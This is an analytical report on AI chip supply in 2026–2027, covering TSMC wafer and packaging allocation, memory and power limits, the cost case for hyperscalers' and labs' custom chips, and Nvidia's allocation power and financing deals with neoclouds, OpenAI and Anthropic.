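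The bank UBS forecasts a lower AI share of 3-nanometer demand, 35% in 2026 and 72% in 2027, according to 华尔街见闻's *谁在抢CoWoS？*, a Chinese article on the competition for packaging. It expects Apple's share to fall from 38% to 14% over the same period, while Nvidia's rises from 10% to 30% and Broadcom's from 10% to 16%. In both forecasts, Nvidia and the custom chips grow together at the expense of consumer electronics. If AI chips do take 86% of the output in 2027, though, few wafers will be left to take from phones, and from then on an extra wafer for Trainium will more often be one that Nvidia doesn't get. TSMC's newer 2-nanometer process will add capacity, but Chen's *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (2026) reported in September that 2-nanometer capacity was short as well.

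### Packaging

The table below gives Morgan Stanley's estimates of demand for CoWoS packaging by customer, which 金融界 reported in September in *大摩回击“AI资本开支见顶论”，预计2028年AI半导体资本开支继续“超车”，2.5D封装产能再增50%* (2026). Broadcom, MediaTek and Marvell order packaging mainly for companies with custom chips.

| Customer | 2026 (thousand wafers) | Share | 2027 (thousand wafers) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 780 | 56% | 1,222 | 49% |
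| Broadcom | 300 | 22% | 484 | 19% |
| AMD | 130 | 9% | 345 | 14% |
| MediaTek | 40 | 3% | 180 | 7% |
| Marvell | 26 | 2% | 90 | 4% |
| All others | 118 | 8% | 188 | 7% |
| Total | 1,394 | 100% | 2,509 | 100% |

Amazon probably accounts for most of the last row in 2026, since an earlier edition of the estimates listed 88,000 wafers for its chips. The estimates change quickly. The May split, which gave Nvidia 60% and Broadcom 15%, implied a total of only about 1 million wafers for 2026.

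Much of the fall in Nvidia's packaging share comes from AMD's larger share rather than from custom chips. In August, Morgan Stanley attributed the shift to demand for processors that run AI agents, according to Yang's *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (2026). About 210,000 of AMD's 345,000 wafers in 2027 are for Venice, a server processor rather than an AI chip. The combined share of Broadcom, MediaTek and Marvell rises from 26% to 30%, but some of Broadcom's wafers are for network switches. Packaging shares are therefore only a rough guide to the custom share.

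In absolute terms, Nvidia gains 442,000 wafers, more than the three design partners' 388,000. This is possible because the industry is adding packaging lines very fast. By the benchmarks Epoch AI uses, TSMC's monthly CoWoS capacity was around 15,000 wafers at the end of 2023. Morgan Stanley expects it to reach 200,000 in 2027 and 260,000 in 2028.

Demand has kept up with the growth in packaging capacity. In July 2026, Wei called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*, 2026). Chiam and colleagues had seen packaging easing in March because TSMC was planning it around the number of wafers it could make, so the wafer and packaging shortages may be harder to separate than either account suggests. In October, TSMC was reportedly considering raising CoWoS prices by up to 20% (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC reportedly weighs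 20% CoWoS price increase*), though the company hadn't confirmed it. New packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, so a customer that wants more capacity next quarter has to get it from another customer's allotment.

In July, supply chain sources estimated the remaining gap at about 20% of demand and expected it to narrow to 10% by the end of 2026, while another forecast had it growing to more than 30% in 2027.

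### Intel and the other packagers

TSMC gives AI chips priority on its full CoWoS packaging lines, so makers of server processors have turned to packaging companies such as ASE, SPIL and Amkor, according to DIGITIMES's *伺服器CPU轉向類CoWoS 日月光與矽品產能2027首超Amkor* (2026). This leaves more of TSMC's capacity for Nvidia and custom chips. DIGITIMES's research arm forecasts that TSMC will still package 85.8% of the 26 million high-end AI chips it expects in 2027 (*2027年高階運算晶片封裝由台積電主導 日月光、艾克爾產能將擴增*, 2026).

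Intel is a more relevant alternative here because its largest outside customers own custom chips. Its packaging method, EMIB, embeds small silicon bridges only where two pieces need to connect, which takes a third to a fifth as much silicon as the single large base used in CoWoS. Amazon uses a version of EMIB for Trainium3. Google plans to use a newer version, EMIB-T, for a TPU it is developing with MediaTek, and Morgan Stanley expects Intel to package nearly 3 million of these TPUs by the end of 2028. Intel's EMIB-T capacity would grow from the equivalent of 5,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2026 to 40,000 to 45,000 in 2028, or 10% to 15% of the market for this type of packaging.

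Custom chips probably do add to total supply here. Google's and Amazon's orders give Intel a reason to build packaging lines, and each chip that Intel packages leaves room at TSMC for another. It is hard to know how much of this would have happened anyway, because Nvidia, which reportedly plans to use Intel's EMIB packaging for a later GPU, might have gone to Intel earlier if Google hadn't. Intel's packaging also doesn't make up for shortages of wafers or memory. The case for added supply would be much stronger if Google also had Intel make the computing silicon, as the analyst in Shilov's article thinks it might have to.

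### Memory and power

High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones. It needs about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, and Chiam and colleagues expect this to approach four times with the generation the industry is adopting in 2026. Memory makers are also short of cleanroom space, so they can make more high-bandwidth memory only by making much less ordinary DRAM.

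Until recently, memory makers had a good reason to favor high-bandwidth memory over ordinary DRAM, because it was more profitable. Then the shortage drove up the price of ordinary DRAM, and profit margins on it approached or passed those on high-bandwidth memory. A chip company that wants extra memory now probably has to pay more than the current contract price. Weak phone sales would help only a little. By Chiam and colleagues' figures, a 10% fall in consumer device shipments would free about 3% of the world's DRAM. If memory makers used all of that capacity for high-bandwidth memory, giving up three bits of ordinary DRAM for each bit, the supply of high-bandwidth memory would rise by roughly a tenth.

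Judging by their specifications, custom chips don't get around this limit. Ironwood has about 83 gigabytes of memory per H100e, Maia 200 about 86, and Trainium3 about 113, compared with 80 for the H100. If memory limits output, making these chips instead of GPUs won't produce more computing power, and making Trainium3 might produce less. Morgan Stanley expects demand for this memory to grow by about 55% in 2027, mainly because of Rubin and Google's TPUs.

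Electricity limits how many chips can run but doesn't directly affect how many TSMC makes. A data center draws roughly twice as much power as the chips inside it, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Based on that ratio and the chips' published specifications, a gigawatt would run about 1.7 million H100e of Maia 200s but only about 1.3 million H100e of Meta's MTIA 400s. An owner short of electricity can therefore add computing power by choosing a more efficient chip, whether custom or merchant. 金融界's report lists land, power and labor among the limits on further growth, but also says the hyperscalers have already built a great deal of data center space for 2027 to 2029. Smaller buyers may find it harder to power any extra GPUs they get.

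### What happens to a GPU that a hyperscaler doesn't buy

Suppose Amazon planned to buy 100,000 Nvidia GPUs but decides to use Trainium instead. Whether anyone else gets those GPUs depends a good deal on when Amazon decides.

If it does so late, Nvidia will already have the wafers and the packaging slots. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC finishes the computing silicon about ten weeks before Nvidia sells a GPU and starts packaging it about eight weeks before the sale. Chip companies negotiate for packaging more than a year ahead. Nvidia would finish the GPUs and sell them to someone else. It would find a buyer quickly, since when SemiAnalysis asked every neocloud it knew for a small cluster in early 2026, other customers had already taken everything.

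The best case for the dispersal claim is that this happens with all 4 million H100e in the replacement case. The world total would then rise to 24 million, and everyone else would have 9.8 million instead of 5.8 million. H would fall to about 59%, even with every custom chip captive.

If Amazon orders Trainium chips while TSMC is still dividing up the following year's capacity, its order competes with Nvidia's for the same wafers. In September, Chen reported that TSMC had given Amazon's chip subsidiary more 3-nanometer capacity. If that capacity would otherwise have gone to Nvidia, Nvidia never makes the GPUs that Amazon no longer wants, so smaller buyers can't get them. On a smaller scale, AMD's chips also compete with each other for capacity. TSMC has to use about 80,000 wafers of CoWoS capacity for AMD's Venice chip in 2027, which leaves less for AMD's AI GPUs.

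Smaller buyers are worst off if the hyperscalers add custom chips without cutting their Nvidia orders, and there is some evidence that this is happening. Epoch AI estimates that Google's and Amazon's shares of Nvidia's data center revenue each rose from about 8% in 2024 to 9% in 2025, while both companies rapidly increased their output of custom chips. Epoch AI also mentions an industry analyst's claim that Google had to buy large numbers of GPUs because it couldn't get enough TPUs.

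The quarter ending in January 2026 looks better for smaller buyers. Nvidia's data center revenue grew 22% from the previous quarter, and Epoch AI notes that customers other than the hyperscalers led the growth. One quarter of data isn't enough to tell whether those customers got Nvidia chips that Google and Amazon no longer needed or were just buying more.

Morgan Stanley's packaging forecast for 2027 gives a rough upper limit on how many Nvidia chips smaller buyers lose to custom chips. If Nvidia received all 388,000 additional wafers of packaging capacity going to Broadcom, MediaTek and Marvell, it would have about a third more packaging than forecast. Smaller buyers could then get at most about a third more Nvidia chips, assuming their share of Nvidia's sales stayed the same. Their actual loss is probably well below that, because Nvidia would also need wafers and memory to match the extra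 packaging, and Google and Amazon would be bidding for the same GPUs if they didn't have TPUs and Trainium.

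## The cost and scale advantages of designing one's own chip

Google and Amazon compete with Nvidia for wafers because they expect a chip of their own to cost less than the GPU it replaces. That expectation is premise E1 of the entrenchment claim. Premise E2 is that only a few firms can afford to design and deploy such chips. The evidence for E1 is good for Google but more limited for the other three companies. E2 looks weaker because OpenAI now has a chip too.

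### Where the savings come from

Gross margin is the share of a company's revenue that remains after it has paid to make its products. Nvidia's was about 75% in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, so its customers paid roughly four dollars for every dollar Nvidia spent on silicon, memory, packaging and assembly. The owner of a custom chip pays for the same things plus its design partner's margin. Broadcom, Google's design partner, doesn't publish a margin for custom chips, but it has told investors that the margin is lower than on its other products. Assuming a 50% margin, a chip that costs a dollar to make would cost Google two dollars, compared with four at Nvidia's margin. At 60%, it would cost $2.50.

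Much of a data center costs the same whichever chips it holds. Huang has said that a one-gigawatt data center costs $50–60 billion and that Nvidia's products can make up more than half of that, according to Reuters (2025). If they make up half, a company that halves that spending lowers the total cost by a quarter.

A custom chip can also be cheaper because it needs fewer features. Nvidia has to satisfy thousands of customers, while Meta can leave out whatever its own models don't need. 杨's *Meta自研AI芯片明年上半年部署，旨在降低成本，减少对英伟达依赖*, a Chinese article from September 2026, reports that Yee Jiun Song, who leads Meta's chip work, said Meta couldn't accept a chip for both training and inference at a scale of several gigawatts if it cost about 30% more than an inference chip.

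Tailoring can also go wrong. Meta ordered an unusual version of an Nvidia server, with one GPU per ordinary processor instead of two, to suit its recommendation systems. Ma, Xie and Martin-Prin (2026), in *Meta's Infrastructure Team Needs A Culture Reset*, calculate that it cost 14% more to own and run than the standard version, and it was a poor fit for the language models that soon became Meta's priority. Designers of a custom chip have to predict what it will be used for even further ahead. Meta has acknowledged, in a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *Meta launches new set of AI chips*, that "AI models are evolving faster than traditional chip development cycles". Microsoft reportedly designed its first Maia more for image processing than for generative AI, which may be why the chip never ran AI services at scale.

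### Who says custom chips are cheaper

Most of the published comparisons are from companies that own or sell the chips. Tom's Hardware collected three of the five comparisons in the table below. The other two are from a talk that Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, gave to investors in September 2026, reported in *TPU 사업, 경쟁사 2배"⋯구글클라우드, AI 칩 사업 키운다* (정, 2026). The last column converts each claim into the cost of doing the same amount of work.

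| Source of the claim | Chip | Compared with | Claim | Cost of the same work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, according to Tom's Hardware | Ironwood | Nvidia GB200 | 44% lower cost per chip | About 39% lower |
| Google | Trillium, the TPU before Ironwood | Nvidia H100 | About 4 times the price-performance | 75% lower |
| Kurian | TPUs, for training | Not stated | 2.7 times the price-performance | 63% lower |
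| Kurian | TPUs, for inference | Not stated | 80% better price-performance | 44% lower |
| Microsoft | Maia 200 | Best other hardware in its fleet | 30% more performance per dollar | 23% lower |

The first row is the most useful for testing E1 because it covers what Google pays for a chip, not what it charges. It compares total cost of ownership, which is the price of the hardware plus the cost of running it. Ironwood's total cost is 44% lower per chip than the Nvidia chip's, but its peak speed is only about 92% as high, so the saving for the same peak performance is 39%. If SemiAnalysis is right that TPUs sustain more of their peak speed than GPUs do, the saving in practice would be about 50%.

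Google's figure for Trillium is based on rental prices, so it partly reflects how much profit each cloud company wants. It also compares a chip from 2024 with one from 2022. Kurian was promoting a product, and 정's article doesn't name the chip he was comparing TPUs with. If it was an older TPU, his numbers show how fast TPUs are improving but not whether they are cheaper than Nvidia's GPUs.

Microsoft's 30% is the smallest claim in the table. For its next chip, the Maia 300, Microsoft has emphasized the number of tokens (pieces of text) processed per watt. InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026) notes that practitioners have questioned the claim. This measure also leaves out the price of the chip. Tom's Hardware also mentions savings of "up to 65%" for custom chips in inference but doesn't name a source.

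Google's choice of chips for its internal work is probably better evidence than any of these. Bajarin (2025) estimated in *Understanding Hyperscaler Custom ASIC Strategy* that the vast majority of Google's internal software ran on TPUs, while most of its GPUs served cloud customers. Google could have used either chip internally, and it has mostly chosen TPUs for years.

### How many chips pay for a design

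A new chip design costs about the same whether its owner makes a thousand chips or a million. The number needed to break even is

N = F / S

where F is the fixed cost of one generation and S is the saving per chip.

By Huang's figures, Nvidia equipment accounts for half of the $60 billion per gigawatt, or $30 billion. A recent Nvidia GPU draws about one kilowatt, or two including its share of the rest of the data center's power, so a gigawatt supports roughly 500,000 GPUs. The equipment therefore costs $60,000 per GPU, including Nvidia's networking and other parts. The other inputs in this example are invented: a custom chip that does the same work costs $42,000 with its networking, or 30% less, and each generation has a fixed cost of $1 billion. The owner then saves $18,000 per chip and breaks even at about 56,000 chips, enough to fill about a ninth of a one-gigawatt data center.

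The fixed cost includes software. A custom chip needs a compiler, which translates a model's code into instructions for the chip, as well as libraries of fast routines and tools for finding errors. Nvidia spreads the cost of its software, CUDA, over all its customers, but the owner of a custom chip may have to pay for all of its software itself. In the example, each additional $500 million spent on software raises the break-even volume by about 28,000 chips.

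Some generations also fail, and the successful ones have to cover their cost. Delays hurt too, because a late chip has to compete with a newer and better GPU. The next table assumes that a dollar spent on Nvidia's equipment buys 30% more performance each year, a figure that is also invented.

| Case | Fixed cost per successful generation | Saving per chip | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | $1 billion | $18,000 | 56,000 |
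| Every second generation fails | $2 billion | $18,000 | 111,000 |
| Six months late | $1 billion | $10,600 | 94,000 |
| One year late | $1 billion | $4,200 | 241,000 |

A chip that is a year late needs more than four times the volume of one that arrives on time to break even. With a delay of about 16 months, the saving is gone and no volume is large enough. A company that designs chips slowly could therefore lose money on them even if it spends tens of billions of dollars a year on computing power. Delay seems a bigger risk for the hyperscalers than the design cost.

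All four companies have the volume, or soon will. Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had about as much peak computing power as 370,000 of the GPUs in the example. Meta has committed to deploying more than a gigawatt of its own chips over 12 months, which would be around 400,000 chips if each draws as much power as an MTIA 400. Google's TPUs were equivalent to almost 1.5 million of these GPUs at the end of 2025, though they span several generations.

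But other companies have the volume too. At $60,000 each, 56,000 GPUs cost $3.4 billion and 241,000 cost about $14 billion. Anthropic's bill for computing power and infrastructure was almost $10 billion in one quarter of 2026. CoreWeave owned the equivalent of about 340,000 of these GPUs at the end of 2025. Design costs keep out universities and small startups, but they don't seem high enough to keep out the largest labs or neoclouds.

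CoreWeave and Oracle have a different reason not to design chips: their customers choose the hardware. In a UBS survey that Bajarin cites, about 64% of technology executives said Nvidia's GPUs would be their primary choice for inference. So to benefit from a custom chip, a company needs to control much of the software that will run on it. OpenAI and Anthropic have that control, and most cloud companies have less.

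### Google is well ahead of the other three

Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, TPUs made up about three-quarters of Google's computing power and Trainium made up a little over a third of Amazon's. Bajarin had put custom chips at about half of Amazon's capacity in early 2025, but Epoch's figure is more recent and takes Amazon's disclosures into account. Microsoft and Meta still depended almost entirely on merchant chips. Kurian told investors that Google's TPU business is more than twice as large as the next hyperscaler's. He has an interest in saying so, but Epoch's estimates are broadly consistent with his claim.

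Amazon has the second most successful program. Trainium3, which has about twice the computing power of Trainium2, became generally available in December 2025. Amazon's cloud chief said at the time that the company was selling Trainium chips as fast as it could make them. OpenAI has since agreed to use 2 gigawatts of them. The next version, Trainium4, appears to be late. In May 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that it was due in late 2026 or early 2027, but Amazon's current date is the second half of 2027. In the break-even example, a delay of that length would remove two-fifths of the saving.

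Amazon also seems to be hedging. Trainium4 will support NVLink Fusion, an Nvidia technology for connecting chips, so Amazon can mix Trainium chips and Nvidia GPUs in one system. This makes Trainium4 easier to adopt, but some Trainium systems will then contain Nvidia's technology.

Microsoft's Maia 200 went into service in January 2026, about six months late. Tom's Hardware attributes the delay to design changes that OpenAI asked for, which made simulations of the chip unstable, and to people leaving the chip team. The chip now runs OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and some of the work for Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Microsoft plans to deploy several gigawatts of Maia chips starting in 2027, according to InfoQ. If that deployment succeeds, Microsoft will need far fewer GPUs for inference.

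Meta's record is the most mixed. According to Dataconomy, it scrapped an early inference chip that did badly in small-scale tests and in 2022 turned to Nvidia for billions of dollars' worth of GPUs. Later versions did better, and Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips on Facebook and Instagram. The MTIA 300, which trains recommendation models, is the first with network interfaces built into the chip package (Krishnamurthy and Bland, 2026, *MTIA 300*).

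Meta's plans for language models depend on later chips. *Meta's Custom AI Chip Timeline Just Got More Interesting* (Curry, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the fourth version had done well in early tests and would reach data centers by September, ahead of schedule. Meta received the first 12 samples of the next chip, the MTIA 450, on September 1. Their performance was within 2% to 3% of simulated performance, according to 杨. Meta expects to use the MTIA 450 in its data centers in the first half of 2027 and the MTIA 500 by the end of that year.

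Meta was developing a chip called Olympus, due in 2028 or 2029, to train large models, but cancelled it. Song emphasized the cost, while Ma and colleagues wrote that the design was too ambitious and the software was far from ready. These explanations are compatible, since cost and delay both make a chip easier to cancel. Another Meta project, Phoebe, should be ready to send to the factory in 2028, although some people at Meta expect it to be cancelled too.

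Around the time of the cancellation, Meta signed a multibillion-dollar deal for Google's TPUs, according to Tech Brew (2026). Since one of the four companies is paying another for chips, it's hard to describe them as a group with a shared cost advantage.

Ma and colleagues report that suppliers have become less willing to prioritize Meta's new chip designs because it has cancelled earlier ones, and that some prefer to work on Amazon's or Google's. If so, Google's lead partly sustains itself, because it has shipped a TPU in every generation and suppliers therefore have less reason to doubt that they will get paid for the next one.

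### OpenAI's Jalapeño

OpenAI and Broadcom took only nine months to get Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip, from initial design to tape-out, when a finished design goes to the factory. OpenAI believes this is the fastest development of any chip of its kind, and says its own models sped up part of the work. All About Industries' *OpenAI and Broadcom Unveil First Jointly Developed AI Chip* suggests that Broadcom's experience and reusable designs probably mattered too.

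OpenAI still has to get its Jalapeño chip into data centers. In June 2026, samples were running OpenAI's models in the lab. According to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026), Broadcom expected the first chips to be in commercial use at Microsoft and other companies by the end of the year, while OpenAI expected significant volume only in 2027. OpenAI has reported substantially better performance per watt than current chips, and Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes gains in efficiency and throughput over Nvidia's Blackwell. But by the time OpenAI has large numbers of Jalapeños, Blackwell's successor, Rubin, will be the more relevant comparison.

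OpenAI wants its chips to account for 10 gigawatts of capacity by 2029, about five times the total it was using at the end of 2025. At Huang's prices, 10 gigawatts of Nvidia-based data centers would cost $500–600 billion. Cheaper chips would lower that cost, but it would still be hundreds of times the $1 billion design cost in the example. E2 covers both designing chips and deploying them at scale, and deployment now looks like the real barrier.

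A lab can get around the cost barrier by having another company pay. Microsoft will probably buy 40% of the Jalapeño chips, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil "Jalapeño," a custom chip built for LLM inference*. Microsoft would then own chips that OpenAI designed and have at least some say over who uses them, so OpenAI would still depend on a cloud company. The chip is also suitable for other companies' language models, but OpenAI hasn't made clear whether the chip will run only OpenAI's models.

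OpenAI also isn't abandoning Nvidia. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* predicts that OpenAI will use the chip for new or heavily used models where it is clearly cheaper, and keep the rest of its fleet. OpenAI would then get some of the savings without having to move all of its software to it.

### Anthropic's 15-person team

Anthropic is at a much earlier stage. On August 5, 2026, it said it was building an in-house team to design chips for Claude. *Anthropic builds in-house chip design team* (Wang, 2026) connects the plan to the shortage of processors. The company was hiring hardware and software engineers to design chips and models together, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic builds custom AI chip team amid hardware shortages*. 华尔街见闻 reported later that month that Anthropic had considered buying the chip startup MatX for $7 billion.

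By November, the team had 15 people and was using Claude in its design work, according to *Anthropic is using Claude to design its own AI chips* (24/7 Wall St., 2026), which relays a report by The Information. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how far along the design is or when production might start. Accounts of the chip's purpose conflict. The 24/7 Wall St. article describes chips that would both train and run Claude, while *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs* (Martindale, 2026) describes inference chips and names Samsung as the reported manufacturer.

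OpenAI will have taken about two years to get from the first design to large volumes. If Anthropic takes as long, its chip won't make much difference before 2028. Until then, the plan may mainly help Anthropic negotiate with its chip suppliers.

### What the design partners get

Fifteen people can't do everything needed to make a leading AI chip, even with a lot of help from Claude. OpenAI could start from its knowledge of its own models because Broadcom already had the other skills. A company that hires Broadcom doesn't have to build these skills itself, which lowers the fixed cost F, but it pays Broadcom part of the saving S.

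Broadcom, which helps other companies design custom chips, more than doubled its AI chip revenue in a year, to $8.4 billion in the quarter that ended in early 2026, and it expects more than $100 billion in 2027. Its chief executive, Hock Tan, argues that a company that wants to lead in AI "cannot, should not rely on some other third-party GPU". But a lab that follows his advice will usually rely on Broadcom or Marvell instead, which together have about 95% of the custom-chip business.

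A large buyer can manage manufacturing and testing itself instead of using a design partner. Ma and colleagues estimate that a team for this would cost "maybe $100 million a year or more". If a generation takes three years and the partner's margin adds $5,000 to each chip (both numbers are invented), the team would pay for itself after 60,000 chips, a volume any of the four companies could easily reach.

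Meta's experience suggests that money isn't the main difficulty. In 2025, it spent more than $2.5 billion on Rivos, a chip startup whose staff could have done this work. Meta then cancelled the Olympus project, which was supposed to use Rivos's technology, and laid off about 30% of the Rivos engineers. It still designs its chips with Broadcom.

Google has brought in more partners. MediaTek already works on TPUs alongside Broadcom, and *Google Commits $12.2B to Marvell for Custom Silicon* (Hart, 2026) describes an agreement that Google reached with Marvell in August 2026. Marvell will help design chips that sit beside TPUs and handle tasks such as moving data between memory, storage and the network. These chips won't replace TPUs, so the deal doesn't directly threaten Broadcom's main work for Google, but it gives Google experience with another supplier that could do more later.

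The agreement includes a warrant, or the right to buy shares at a fixed price, for up to $12.2 billion of stock. Hart writes that Google issued the warrant to Marvell. But in similar deals, such as AMD's with OpenAI, the chip supplier gives the warrant to its customer as a reward for large orders, so Marvell may have issued it to Google. In either case, the $12.2 billion is the price of the shares, not an amount Google has promised to spend on chips.

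OpenAI and Anthropic are in a weaker position than Google because they have no earlier generations of chips to build on and no second partner working on their chips. OpenAI also shares Broadcom with Google and Meta. Broadcom reserves packaging capacity for all its customers, and when there isn't enough, it has some influence over whose chips come first. A lab that designs its own chip to avoid depending on Nvidia's allocation decisions could still have to wait behind Google for capacity at Broadcom.

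## Nvidia's power to decide who gets chips

Many of Nvidia's customers face a chip shortage in which Nvidia decides whose order comes first, as Broadcom does for labs waiting for packaging. There is good evidence that Nvidia has this power, which is premise D1 of the dispersal claim. But Nvidia has used it partly to build up companies that compete with the hyperscalers, so weakening it might not spread computing power as much as the dispersal claim assumes.

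### What a shortage lets a seller do

Suppose Nvidia can make 100,000 GPUs in a quarter and buyers want 150,000 at its current price. It could raise the price until buyers wanted only 100,000, and the chips would go to those willing to pay the most. If it keeps the price the same, Nvidia has to decide which orders wait.

Nvidia's choice of who gets chips also matters more when it charges less than buyers would pay. A buyer that values a $60,000 GPU at $90,000 loses $30,000 if Nvidia turns it away, while one that values it at $60,000 loses nothing. Delays are expensive too. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs, and at that rate a cloud company that gets the same number three months late misses almost $2.8 billion in rent.

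Nvidia seems to be selling below the price that would end the shortage. In November 2025, it announced that cloud GPUs were "sold out". In its quarterly report for May to July 2026, Nvidia (2026) still described "certain supply constraints" and said its prices generally don't follow short-term changes in its costs. Its gross margin stayed between 74.8% and 75.0% in three consecutive quarters up to October 2026. The margin would probably have moved more if Nvidia had let the shortage set its prices.

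This evidence is indirect because Nvidia's contract prices are mostly secret. Component costs were also rising (S&P Global, 2026), so Nvidia must have raised some prices or sold a more profitable mix of products to keep its margin steady.

Nvidia may have good reasons not to charge as much as it could. A much higher price would make custom chips more attractive and shift sales toward the richest buyers, several of which are designing their own.

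### Nvidia's own account

On an earnings call in February 2024, Jensen Huang told investors that Nvidia allocates chips "fairly" and tries not to send them to data centers that aren't ready. Huang resigned as chief executive in November 2026. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer and now also interim chief executive, told analysts that "it's business as usual at Nvidia" (Wheatley, 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*).

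It makes sense for Nvidia to check that a customer's data center is ready before supplying GPUs, since they can't be used until it is. This rule favors companies that already have land, power and buildings, and the hyperscalers have the most. But Nvidia now also helps selected customers get ready by guaranteeing their leases or securing sites for them, so it can influence who gets chips first while still following its own rule.

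Nvidia's queue isn't public, but outsiders can see some of the companies that get a new generation early. Nvidia began shipping its Vera Rubin systems in the quarter that ended in October 2026. Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, lists racks running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius. CoreWeave and Nebius are neoclouds far smaller than Amazon or Meta, which aren't on the list. Google is on it despite having the most successful custom chip, which counts against the idea that Nvidia simply punishes companies for designing their own. Amazon might be absent only because it was installing its racks a little later.

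### Bundles, stakes and guarantees

Nvidia increasingly sells complete systems. A Vera Rubin NVL72 rack combines GPUs with Nvidia's CPUs and networking, so a company that wants the GPUs in this form has to buy the rest too. Nvidia's software advantage makes it harder to buy elsewhere.

Nvidia also has some influence over how many chips its competitors can make. Its purchase commitments, mainly for memory and factory capacity, rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July. By October they had reached $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Some of this money will pay for new capacity that wouldn't otherwise exist, but when Nvidia reserves existing capacity, less is left for custom chips.

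The most visible change in 2026 was the amount of financial support Nvidia gave its customers and partners. The figures in the table come from Nvidia's filing for the quarter that ended on July 26. The filing also covers the Ohio guarantee from August.

| Type of support | Amount | What Nvidia gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equity investments | $99 billion held, $25 billion more committed | Shares in AI labs, infrastructure companies and others |
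| Agreements to rent capacity from AI clouds | $36 billion | Chip sales and possibly a share of the clouds' rental revenue |
| Data center leases intended for other companies | $20 billion | Sites it can pass on |
| Lease guarantees for AI clouds | Up to $3.5 billion | More data centers for its chips |
| Guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio site | Up to $105 billion | A site almost exclusively for its chips |

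These amounts shouldn't be added together, because the $99 billion is what the investments are worth, including large gains, while the guarantees are the most Nvidia could have to pay. Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on shares in the first half of its 2027 fiscal year, compared with $1.2 billion a year earlier. Not all of the $42.4 billion went to companies that buy its chips.

#### Neoclouds

CoreWeave is the best-known case. In September 2025, it disclosed an order with an initial value of $6.3 billion, under which Nvidia would buy, through April 2032, any of CoreWeave's capacity that other customers didn't want. In January 2026, Nvidia bought $2 billion of CoreWeave's shares.

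Nvidia has since turned the first of these deals into a more general arrangement. A neocloud that wants to borrow to buy GPUs has to convince a bank that it will have enough customers. Nvidia promises to pay for a minimum share of the capacity, typically for six years, which satisfies the bank. In exchange, Nvidia takes a cut of the rental revenue above that minimum, according to Fortune (2026).

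Suppose a new data center could bring in $1 billion a year and Nvidia guarantees $600 million of that. If other customers rent all the capacity, Nvidia pays nothing and may receive a share of the revenue. If they rent only $300 million worth, Nvidia pays for another $300 million. The neocloud can also take capacity back from Nvidia when someone else offers more. These terms are generous, but Nvidia offers them only to "select" partners, which have to buy its equipment.

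In August 2026, Nvidia announced preliminary agreements with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure over time. The investors would judge each project themselves, and Nvidia could choose to guarantee part of a project's remaining value.

#### OpenAI and Anthropic

In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in stages as OpenAI installed 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. In February 2026, OpenAI announced a $30 billion investment from Nvidia instead. Nvidia had also agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, a few weeks after Anthropic's deal for up to a million TPUs. In the same agreement, Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft's cloud, running on Nvidia's chips.

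Huang told investors that month that Nvidia took such stakes to extend the reach of its software platform and because he expected very high returns (*NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, 2025). In giving the first reason, he came close to saying that the investments help keep labs on Nvidia's chips. The labs use other chips too, since OpenAI now has Jalapeño and Anthropic still relies heavily on TPUs and Trainium.

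### The Ohio guarantee

Nvidia's largest commitment to a single lab's computing power is a guarantee for a data center campus in Pike County, Ohio. SoftBank-owned SB Energy will build the campus, and OpenAI has signed a 20-year lease. Press reports in July 2026 said Nvidia planned to guarantee $250 billion, but the deal it signed in August limited the guarantee to $105 billion.

Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, explains that Nvidia would have to pay only if OpenAI defaulted on a lease or became insolvent. SB Energy would first have to look for another tenant at the same price and, if that failed, try to sell the site. Nvidia would then cover any remaining shortfall, up to the guarantee's limit, and OpenAI has agreed to repay Nvidia. Dina emphasizes that the guarantee covers the value of the buildings, while Nvidia says it also covers parts of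 the lease and power payments.

The guarantee takes effect in nine phases, starting in 2028 or soon after. It shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent and ends early if OpenAI gets a good enough credit rating.

In return, the site will host only Nvidia's AI systems, with limited exceptions. Nvidia is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy (Nvidia, 2026). The first half of the site will have 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment, more than twice the total capacity OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Nvidia can extend the deal to another 3.75 gigawatts.

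Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* estimates that filling the first half once would take about 1.5 million GPUs and bring in $150–200 billion. At a 75% gross margin, Nvidia's gross profit would be about $112–150 billion, more than the entire guarantee. OpenAI could then replace the chips several times over the 20 years. The deal looks attractive for Nvidia even with a fairly high chance of default, as long as OpenAI buys the first set of chips before getting into trouble.

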